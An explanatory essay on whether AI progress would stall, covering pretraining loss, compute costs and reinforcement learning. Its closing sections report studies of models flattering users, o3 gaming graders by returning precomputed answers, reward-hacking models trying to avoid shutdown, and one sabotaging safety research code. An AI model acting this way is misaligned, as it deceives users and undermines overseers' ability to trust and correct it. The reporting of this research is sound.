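For years, outsiders could not check claims about pretraining because the leading companies kept their losses secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. By Raschka's definition, these models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%.

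Loss fell very unevenly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If Gates had been talking only about pretraining at OpenAI, he would have been roughly right for more than two years. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, calculated that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times faster.

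That rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, with two years of accumulated research taking effect at once. Mowshowitz also reports that the test sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and if the figures don't correct for this, the flat period may look flatter or steeper than it was. If gw is right, though, the delay came from a problem at one company rather than a limit of the method.

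Data from a second company, Anthropic, also show pretraining still improving. In December, its co-founder Jared Kaplan, who earlier co-led the 2020 study of scaling laws, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which shows the company's losses falling over time. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes a large drop for an unreleased model from November. The two companies test on different data, so only the trends are comparable.

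*Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, and that Kaplan credits better algorithms. A scaling law describes how much a model improves with more compute under a given method, so a better method can beat its predictions. Marcus had warned that the laws might not hold, but when OpenAI's model loss departed from the usual pattern of diminishing returns in 2026, it did so by falling faster.

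### Loss, benchmark scores and usefulness

A model's benchmark scores can rise a great deal while its pretraining loss stays the same. The table gives figures from Anthropic's comparison, as listed in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
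| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning, which does not change a model's pretraining loss. The exact gaps are uncertain because Anthropic's scores come from different test set-ups, but an independent index also shows no plateau in these years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, even though OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed for most of that time.

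In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress doesn't depend on loss, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, benchmark scores still rose about half as fast as the best scores overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Conversely, Radar Digital reports that when OpenAI's loss fell suddenly in 2026, METR found no matching speed-up in measures of ability.

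A model's usefulness depends on more than its size. The raters in OpenAI's 2022 experiment preferred a small model that followed instructions to a far larger one that often didn't. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it use that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply the knowledge to a task. Critics who saw progress slow in one of these areas often concluded that it had slowed in all of them. Forecasts based on loss are also limited, because nobody knows in advance which abilities a lower loss will bring. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale.

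## Whether rising compute costs would halt progress

Between 2018 and 2022, several analysts argued that progress would slow because the largest experiments would become unaffordable. Under the scaling laws of 2020, halving a language model's loss would take about a million times as much compute, and the price of compute was falling far too slowly to offset that increase.

### The trend from 2012 to 2018

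Most claims that rising compute costs would halt progress started from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimates the compute used to train well-known systems since AlexNet. AlexNet was trained for five or six days on two graphics chips, which comes to about 0.006 petaflop/s-days if the chips worked at a third of their top speed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a version of DeepMind's Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself, took about 1,860, over 300,000 times as much. On the line of best fit, training compute doubled every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

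Chips had improved, but most of the growth in compute came from using more chips for longer. In the 2022 revision of their paper, Thompson and colleagues give the example of a 2020 image classifier that trained for 11 days on 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Adding compute this way raises the cost roughly in proportion, so the cost of the largest experiments was rising almost as fast as their compute.

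OpenAI's researchers accepted that cost would eventually end the trend, but they thought the trend could last several more years if there was enough money to be made. They believed the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

### When the money would run out

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford to continue the trend. The compute used in the largest experiment was growing tenfold a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every four to twelve years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. Amazon and Google each had a research budget of about $20 billion a year, enough for one experiment 2,000 times as expensive. A 2,000-fold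 increase is about 3.3 tenfold increases, so the cost would reach that limit in 3.7 to 4.6 years.

A government could sustain the trend for longer. The United States spent about 1% of its GDP on the Manhattan Project. The same share of GDP in 2018 was $200 billion, which the trend would reach in five or six years. Specialized chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four more years. Carey concluded that the trend could continue for at most 3.5 to 10 years, and stressed that it might stop sooner.

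Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that if compute had been growing faster than people realised, then each unit of compute had contributed less to progress than they realised, and the growth would be harder to sustain. Barring major changes, he expected progress to "slow down pretty soon". He noted that people in the drug industry treat it as bad news when research spending grows exponentially but new drugs arrive at the same rate as before. A 2019 forum post, *On AI and Compute*, replied that people might have been underrating the systems instead of overrating the returns to compute. Nobody could measure general ability well enough to tell which was right.

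Pesenti was in a better position than either to know what companies would pay. In a July 2019 talk covered by VentureBeat (2019), he said that companies like Facebook and Google could afford only so much compute for one experiment, and that "we are reaching that already", as Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says* quotes him. He still saw gains from more compute, but he worried that they would cost too much and wanted better software and hardware to compensate. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* took his "hit the wall" interview with Wired that December to mean that AI in its current form was reaching its limits, at least for a while.

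### The computational limits paper

Carey had asked how long compute could keep growing. Thompson and colleagues tried to work out, using theory and empirical evidence, how much compute further progress would need.

The theory starts from the fact that deep networks often have more weights than training examples, which makes them flexible enough to learn almost any pattern. If the number of weights has to grow along with the number of examples, n, then training compute grows at least as n², because every example passes through every weight. Statistical theory also says that prediction error generally falls no faster than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes at least four times as many examples, and sixteen times as much compute. If performance means 1/error, then:

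compute ≥ constant × performance⁴

This is a minimum, and real systems could do much worse. For the empirical part, Thompson and colleagues collected 1,058 papers on five tasks. Few reported their compute, and only image classification on ImageNet had enough data for a solid estimate. The researchers plotted each system's error against its compute, both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a straight line. The slope implied that compute grew as the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 13.9. Differences in compute explained 43% of the variation in the results.

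They also measured compute by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This measure, called "hardware burden", gave an exponent of about 14. The 2022 revision, which covered 1,527 papers, put the exponent for the first measure at 12.5 and the share of variation explained at 71%.

Small differences between these exponents greatly change the projected compute. The best ImageNet system in 2020 had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train, by the paper's rounded figure. Reducing the error to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement (11.5 / 5), so compute has to grow by a factor of 2.3 raised to the exponent.

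| Exponent | Where it comes from | Extra compute to reach 5% error | Cost, starting from $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Theoretical minimum | 28 times | $28 million |
| 9 | 2020 estimate, from operations | 1,800 times | $1.8 billion |
| 12.5 | 2022 revision, from operations | 33,000 times | $33 billion |
| 14 | 2020 estimate, from hardware | 116,000 times | $116 billion |

The last row corresponds to the paper's own projection, which rounds to 100,000 times the compute and 10¹¹ dollars, or $100 billion. The confidence interval of 7 to 13.9 alone gives a range of 340 to 107,000 times the compute. Thompson's team also fitted an exponential curve, which matched the data about equally well and gave a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars. The data could show that progress had been expensive, but could not be used to determine whether the next big step would cost a few hundred million dollars or more money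 than exists.

### Objections to the estimate

Critics objected to fitting one line through results from many different papers, because each point represents a different network with its own design, training method and sometimes extra data. Kaplan's team had measured scaling in controlled experiments, training one kind of model at many sizes, but the first version of Thompson's paper didn't use such experiments. In the revision, Thompson's team argued that pooling results captures innovation across the field, which an experiment on a single design can't do.

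However, newer systems tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted through all the pooled systems attributes to compute some of the improvement that came from better methods. When the revised analysis also accounts for the year, error falls by about 5% a year at a given level of compute. With that version's exponent of about 15, this is equivalent to slightly more than doubling the compute every year. The paper's own data therefore show steady algorithmic progress, which a projection at fixed efficiency leaves out.

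The estimates for the other tasks were much weaker. The paper projects that reducing the error to 2% on CoNLL 2003, a test of finding names in news text, would cost 10³⁵ dollars, but only 13 models on that test had usable hardware data.

Thompson's team did not expect anyone to spend these sums. They wrote that deep learning could not reach the targets "along current trends", and used the projections to show how much more efficient it would have to become. They noted that the observed exponents were far above the theoretical minimum of 4, so there was room to improve, and that algorithms had improved rapidly before. But they doubted that the methods then available would be enough. They were looking for a factor of 100,000, while one way of compressing networks had reduced compute by a factor of two and another by a factor of eight. Compression also mostly reduces the compute needed to run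 a finished model, not to train it. They expected performance to stagnate unless researchers made large changes to deep learning or moved to other kinds of machine learning.

### The trendline that passed American GDP

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, estimated the cost of following OpenAI's compute trend. Renting enough of Google's TPUs for one petaflop/s-day cost about $450, assuming they ran constantly at full speed. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, or $1.65 million at that price, though Lohn and Musser thought the real cost was probably closer to $4.6 million. OpenAI's trend implied a model requiring just over a million petaflop/s-days by the end of 2021, which would cost more than $450 million.

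If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, costs would have become absurd within a few years. The largest training run would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than American GDP by June 2026. Cheaper chips would delay this only slightly. If compute per dollar doubled every four years, the cost would pass GDP in November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027.

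The supply of chips and the memory on each one also seemed likely to limit growth in compute. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 training a single model would require every AI chip in every cloud data centre for three years. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Megatron-Turing, a 2021 language model with 530 billion weights, needed 280 chips to hold each copy, and traffic between chips was becoming a bottleneck.

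Lohn and Musser expected the trend in compute growth to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. They wrote that "AI progress will not grind to a halt", but thought better algorithms would probably not fully make up for slower growth in compute. Matching AlexNet's accuracy took 25 times fewer operations in 2018 than in 2012, while compute increased 300,000-fold over about the same period. They advised governments to invest in skilled researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on computing.

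### Where the trend broke

The 3.4-month trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. By the figures above, GPT-3 used slightly less than twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, although it came out more than two and a half years later.

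Carey, Lohn and Musser were therefore right that the trend could not last. Garfinkel was wrong to infer that slower growth in compute would mean slower progress, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out in these years. The record for the largest training run measures how much compute one team used on one problem, which in 2017 was Go. Language models started far below that record, so they could grow enormously while it barely moved, and GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2. The same amount of compute was also far more useful for learning from text than for learning a board game.

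After GPT-3, compute growth resumed at a slower rate. In 2022 Epoch AI, using a larger set of systems, found that compute had doubled about every six months since the start of the deep learning era. It repeated Carey's calculation with that figure and got 8, 12 or 18 more years of growth, depending on how quickly chips improved. Carey's method was sound, but the result depended heavily on a growth rate measured from a few record-setting systems.

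Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, about half OpenAI's earlier figure. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 each dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance every year. Together, these two trends would increase compute about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49), close to Epoch's estimate. So Lohn and Musser were right that most of the growth would have to come from higher spending rather than cheaper chips.

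Actual training compute fell far below the old trend's projection for June 2026. At $450 per petaflop/s-day, the American GDP would have bought about 5 × 10³⁰ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists in its summary of key findings, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, which is ten thousand times less. Companies often keep their compute secret, so there may be larger runs, but none large enough to close this gap.

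### Why companies kept paying

Pesenti was wrong about what companies could afford. GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million to train, many times more than the experiments of 2019. Epoch AI cites press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By the same estimates, Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling every year and OpenAI's is tripling.

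The 2026 figure covers running models for customers as well as training them, and no published figure for a single training run is near Carey's limit of $20 billion. But he chose that limit because it was a large technology company's entire research budget in 2018. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic, which did not exist in 2018, was spending on compute and infrastructure at an annual rate of almost twice that amount. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies' capital investments will total $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027.

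The early estimates were based on training as a research expense, limited by what a company or government would tolerate spending. After ChatGPT, training became an investment in a product to sell. OpenAI describes its growth as a loop in which compute supports research, research improves products, and revenue from the products pays for more compute. In 2018, its researchers had said that the trend's continuation depended on a sufficient economic incentive. That incentive turned out to be very large, but compute still did not keep doubling every 3.4 months. It is unclear whether revenue will justify the spending, and a fall in investment would make Pesenti's argument relevant again.

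Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that the trend would break and that progress would continue. They also expected developers to shift partly from increasing compute towards efficiency and specialised applications, but the leading companies pursued efficiency and more compute together.

### Results on the chosen tests

Thompson's team set targets on named tests, so their projections are easier to check than most. The table compares four of these projections with the best results listed in the July 2022 revision.

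| Test | Error in 2020 | First target | Projected cost of target | Best error by July 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying photographs) | 11.5% | 5% | $10¹¹ | 9.0% |
| MS COCO (locating objects) | 46.7% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | 36.7% |
| CoNLL 2003 (finding names) | 6.5% | 2% | $10³⁵ | 5.4% |
| WMT 2014 (English to French) | 54.4% | 30% | $10¹⁵ | 53.6% |

Two years is a short time, but no system had reached any of the targets, and translation scores had barely improved. On its own, the table supports the prediction that these scores would be hard to improve.

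The tests are part of the reason. People hired online labelled ImageNet's photographs, and some of the labels are wrong. Others are arguable, because a photograph may show several objects but the test accepts only one answer. If 5% of the test labels were wrong, a system that recognised every object perfectly would still have a 5% error rate, and could only do better by learning to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. A curve that ignores this minimum will show the compute needed for each further improvement rising steeply as systems approach it, and the rise will look like a limit of deep learning.

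The same problem is worse for translation. The "error" in the table is 100 minus the BLEU score, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a reference version. Thompson's team note that even a human translator may not get a perfect score, since there are many good ways to translate a sentence. Reaching 30% error would mean choosing mostly the same words as one particular translator, which more compute can't achieve and customers don't need.

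The revised paper leaves out models that generate language because the team wanted tests with exact right and wrong answers, which let them measure error precisely. That was reasonable for a statistical study, but most of the growth in ability and spending that followed was in language-generating models.

### Cheaper results

Any given level of ability also soon became much cheaper, which worked against the cost argument. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of using a language model with a given benchmark score may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the score.

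The rate also depends heavily on the test. In another study that *The Price of Progress* cites, the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

These are the costs of running models, whereas the critics were talking about the costs of training them. Thompson's team had drawn this distinction when they discussed compression. The price of using a given level of ability can fall sharply while the newest model costs more than ever to train, and that is what happened. The two costs are still connected, because cheaper answers let developers sell far more of them, which helps pay for training. Some of the same improvements in method also make training more efficient.

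### How long compute can keep growing

The economic argument still applies to the present rate of growth, because training compute cannot grow fivefold a year for long in an economy that grows by a few per cent. One limit is the length of training runs, which for leading models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

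The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Leading developers have increased their compute faster than this by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Once they hold most of the supply, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply does.

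*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. In 2018, Carey had taken $200 billion as the most the American government might spend on one experiment.

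## Whether reinforcement learning would stay wasteful and brittle

AlphaGo Zero used a huge amount of compute partly because a system that learns by trial and error has to generate its own training data. In 2018 such systems needed so much data, and failed so often, that many researchers doubted they would be useful outside games. Irpan at Google Brain wrote the most detailed complaint.

### Why one number per attempt teaches slowly

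At each step, the learning system, or agent, observes the state of its environment, such as the pixels on an Atari screen. It selects an action using its policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The environment returns a reward and a new state. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to more reward more likely, and the loop repeats with the new policy.

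DQN, DeepMind's first Atari system, does this indirectly. Its network predicts the value of each action, meaning the total reward that should follow. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, give the quantity whose square it tries to reduce:

reward + γ × (highest predicted value in the next state) − (predicted value of the action taken)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At the common setting of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much as an immediate one. Nobody tells the agent which action was best. It learns partly from its own value predictions, which are mostly wrong early in training.

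*Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw*, a 2018 essay by Andrey Kurenkov in The Gradient, compares the method to learning a board game from only the legal moves and the final result. After a loss, the player doesn't know which move was the mistake. A bad move in a game the player wins gets the same credit as a good one, and it takes many games to tell them apart.

Information theory gives a rough measure of how little an agent can learn from the result of a game. If the chance of winning is p, the result carries on average −p·log₂(p) − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits of information. That is one bit at even odds and only 0.08 bits when the agent wins 1% of the time. If the agent never wins, the results carry no information and it learns nothing from them. A label that picks one of ImageNet's thousand categories can carry about ten bits, and it applies to a single photograph instead of hundreds of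 moves.

### Irpan's complaints

Irpan started with sample efficiency, or how much experience a system needs to learn a task. Rainbow combined six improvements to DQN and was the best system of its day at Atari games. By his reading of its results, it took about 18 million frames per game to reach the median human level across 57 games. At 60 frames a second, that is about 83 hours of play for games that most people pick up in a few minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames, and DQN did not reach that level in 200 million.

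His next complaint was that rewards must describe exactly what the designer wants. In a boat-racing game, an agent scored more by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. Another team wanted a robot arm to lift a Lego block and rewarded it for the height of the block's bottom face, but the arm learned to tip the block over. Researchers call this reward hacking. Irpan thought it was less common than getting stuck on a poor strategy. For example, a simulated two-legged robot that should have learned to run learned to fall forward, which earned some reward, then to flip, which earned more, and ended up moving along on its back.

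He also found the results unreliable. On one of the simplest tasks available, balancing a simulated pendulum, three of his ten runs failed, although they differed only in the random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices). He wrote that "a 30% failure rate counts as working".

Henderson, Islam and colleagues had measured this instability more carefully in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). They ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves showed a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0016), even though the algorithm was the same. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), none of the papers that Henderson's team reviewed had used more than five seeds, so some published improvements may have been due to luck.

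Details that papers often left out also affected results. Henderson's team tested three groups' code for the same algorithm with the same settings, and got average scores of 1,939, 834 and 205. With another algorithm, using a larger network lowered the score from 2,201 to −1,180. Multiplying every reward by a constant, which doesn't change the best policy, could stop an agent from learning at all.

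Agents that did learn often failed when their environment changed slightly. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained A3C, a DeepMind algorithm, on the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Without further training, A3C did badly on altered versions of the game, such as one with a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus cited the test in 2018 as evidence that such systems don't learn what a wall or a paddle is. The team's own system did better on every variation, but it had the advantage of receiving a list of the objects in the game, which most Atari agents have to find in the pixels.

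### The ways out he listed

Despite all this, Irpan saw "no reason why deep RL couldn't work, given more time", and listed several ways it might. Faster hardware would make wasted experience matter less. Agents could learn from signals other than the reward, or build a model of their environment and practise inside it. They could learn the reward function from human ratings instead of relying on a hand-written formula. Knowledge from earlier tasks could give them a better starting point, and training on more varied environments could stop them from overfitting to one. Developers could use reinforcement learning "just as the fine-tuning step", after a network had learned most of what it needed in some other way. The original AlphaGo had worked like this, imitating human games before it played against itself.

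He had no timetable, but he told readers to ask him again in a few years. Kurenkov came closer to claiming that there was a ceiling on what learning from scratch could achieve. He thought it was the wrong approach for most problems, despite its success at Go, and that agents needed prior experience or instructions.

### Human-level Atari in two hours

Atari 100k, a test introduced in 2019, gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or slightly under two hours of play. Rainbow used 45 times as many frames.

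Agents did poorly at first. One early entry, described in *CURL* (2020), was Rainbow with its settings retuned for the smaller budget. It reached a median of 16% of human performance. CURL's own agent, which was also trained to recognise two crops of the same screen as the same image, reached about 18%.

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a system that passed the human median. Its network learns a model of the game that predicts rewards and the next internal state, and the system searches ahead in that model before acting. The network is trained to make the predicted state match its own encoding of the next screen, so it can learn from every frame, including the many in which it scores nothing. The system also revisits old experience with its newest model to replace outdated estimates of how good each position was.

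*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, which also learns a model of its environment. It trains its policy on sequences of events generated by the model instead of searching ahead during play. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, which has no such model and is closer to Rainbow, but uses a much larger network and updates it eight times for every action. To stop the network from overfitting to its early experience, BBF regularly resets some of the weights to random values.

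| System | Year | Median score (human = 100%) | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, retuned | 2019 | 16% | 29% |
| CURL | 2020 | 18% | 38% |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 109% | 194% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 49% | 112% |
| BBF | 2023 | 92% | 225% |

The median is a better guide than the mean, which is inflated by a few games in which agents score many times more than people. By the median, researchers answered Irpan's best-known complaint in less than four years, using learned models and extra learning signals, two of the remedies he had named.

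However, the test uses 26 games instead of Rainbow's 57, and it leaves out Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring at all. These systems also make up for having less experience by doing more computation on each frame, and they still learn each game separately, from scratch. In a 2021 contest, hand-written programs beat neural networks at NetHack, a much more complicated dungeon game.

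Reinforcement learning also became more stable. Tessler replied to Irpan two years later in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, arguing that researchers had dealt with most of the problems Irpan raised and that agents now found good solutions consistently. Tessler still thought that results depended too much on tuning. One algorithm did best on a hopping task with a discount factor of 0.99 but needed a higher one for swimming. It had reportedly failed completely on another task, but only needed better settings.

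DreamerV3 is the best answer to this objection, since it used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, including Minecraft, where it was the first system to collect diamonds without human examples. It compresses large numbers with the function sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1), which turns a reward of 10 into 2.4 and a reward of 1,000 into 6.9. This greatly reduces its sensitivity to the scale of rewards, one of the problems Henderson's team had found.

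Robots were harder, because nobody can run them at thousands of times normal speed. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to manipulate a Rubik's Cube. Irpan gives its success rate as 60% for average scrambles and 20% for the hardest. By 2024, developers mostly trained robots to imitate people. *Switching to AI Safety* (Irpan, 2024) explains that imitation was easier to debug and showed results sooner. Reinforcement learning appealed mainly because it could exceed human ability, but a lack of superhuman ability wasn't what held robots back.

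### Reinforcement learning on top of a language model

The method finally became useful to hundreds of millions of people through chatbots. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the fine-tuning stage in which a second network, the reward model, learns to predict people's judgments. People usually compare two answers at a time, and the reward model gives each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

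probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. These scores then serve as the language model's rewards. A penalty for moving too far from the original model's probabilities keeps the trained model writing normal text.

This learns a formula for a good answer from people, as Irpan had suggested, so nobody has to write one. But it uses fairly little trial and error. In *Late o1 Thoughts* (Irpan, 2024), he gave the penalty much of the credit and agreed with Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, that the method "is barely RL". In another post, Irpan (2024) noted that OpenAI's small instruction-trained model already beat the original GPT-3 before the human feedback stage. This surprised him because he had guessed in 2020 that giving a text predictor any sense of intent would be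 much harder than it sounded.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers comes closer to the original idea. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering, but published few details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first version, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model. It received rewards for correct answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. A simple program could check the answers, so DeepSeek did not need a reward model.

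For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Subtracting the mean, 0.25, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

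This worked because the pretrained model, with its starting score of 15.6%, already succeeded often enough to learn from its successes. A network with random weights would never solve a competition problem, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, given many tries at each problem, the original models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. In those experiments, which used fairly small open models, training mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach.

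This is almost exactly what Irpan meant by the fine-tuning step. In *The Paradigm*, jbetker (2025) describes it as the common recipe behind a decade of breakthroughs, from AlphaGo to ChatGPT. That is a little overstated, because his list includes OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2, which Kurenkov says learned purely by playing against itself.

Irpan did not expect the fine-tuning step to become so important so soon. In January 2024 he thought that extra compute was usually better spent on pretraining or supervised training. By August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* took GPT-5 as a sign that OpenAI had concluded it was better spent on reinforcement learning, because the model probably didn't have a much better pretrained base than its predecessors. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* repeats LeCun's 2016 comparison of machine learning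 to a cake, with pretraining as the bulk of it and reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, but adds that for agents, reinforcement learning may now take a larger share of the compute.

Once one model has learned to reason through reinforcement learning, developers can train other models on its outputs without repeating the wasteful part of the process. Willison (2025) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that about 800,000 good samples from DeepSeek-R1 were enough to turn other models into reasoners.

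### Reward hacking in language models

In 2018, Irpan listed conditions that made reinforcement learning likely to succeed, including almost unlimited experience and a clear reward that an agent could not game. Competition mathematics comes close to meeting these conditions, but most useful work does not.

Human approval, for instance, is an imperfect measure of how good an answer is. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter its users. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, and people tend to like flattery. Willison recounts that the automated tests looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

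Models can also exploit the programs that check code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research engineering tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of more general tasks. This may be because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 instead found the correct answer that the grader had already computed and returned it. When researchers asked o3 whether such cheating fitted what the user wanted, it consistently answered no.

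Unlike the boat-racing agent, which had no way to represent what its designers intended, o3 could describe the user's intention and still acted against it. So a better understanding of the task doesn't remove the problem Irpan described, because training rewards whatever passes the check.

Models that learn to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Evans and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing a text with the words a grader was looking for. Some of the models then tried to avoid being shut down, though none of the examples involved shutdown. These models learned from written examples rather than by trial and error, but Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, found a similar effect after reinforcement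 learning on programming tasks. In one test, the resulting model tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time.

### Narrow skills and long attempts

A pretrained model handles an unfamiliar request far better than A3C handled an extra wall. It is less clear how much of what the model learns from reinforcement learning carries over to other tasks. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. The essay argues that developers would not need to train so many of these skills separately if they transferred easily. This is indirect evidence, since a developer may pay for Excel practice simply because its customers use Excel a lot.

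Experiments suggest that reinforcement learning transfers better than the main alternative, training a model to imitate written solutions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on mathematics both ways. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other areas, while imitation often made it worse.

The shortage of information is worse on long tasks. If a model writes 50,000 tokens while working on a piece of software and then passes or fails a test, the result provides at most one bit of information, while 50,000 tokens of pretraining text provide a correct answer for every token. In October 2025, Karpathy described this as "sucking supervision through a straw". Scoring each step would help, but DeepSeek's researchers tried this and found that it was hard to judge whether a step was correct and easy for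 a model to exploit the scores. They also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

Other developers have since got much further with software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that models can often complete very large programming projects if the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. Its author expected models to reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days, not months. Learning little from each attempt has therefore not stopped models from completing long tasks, at least where developers can run a huge number of attempts and grade them with a program.

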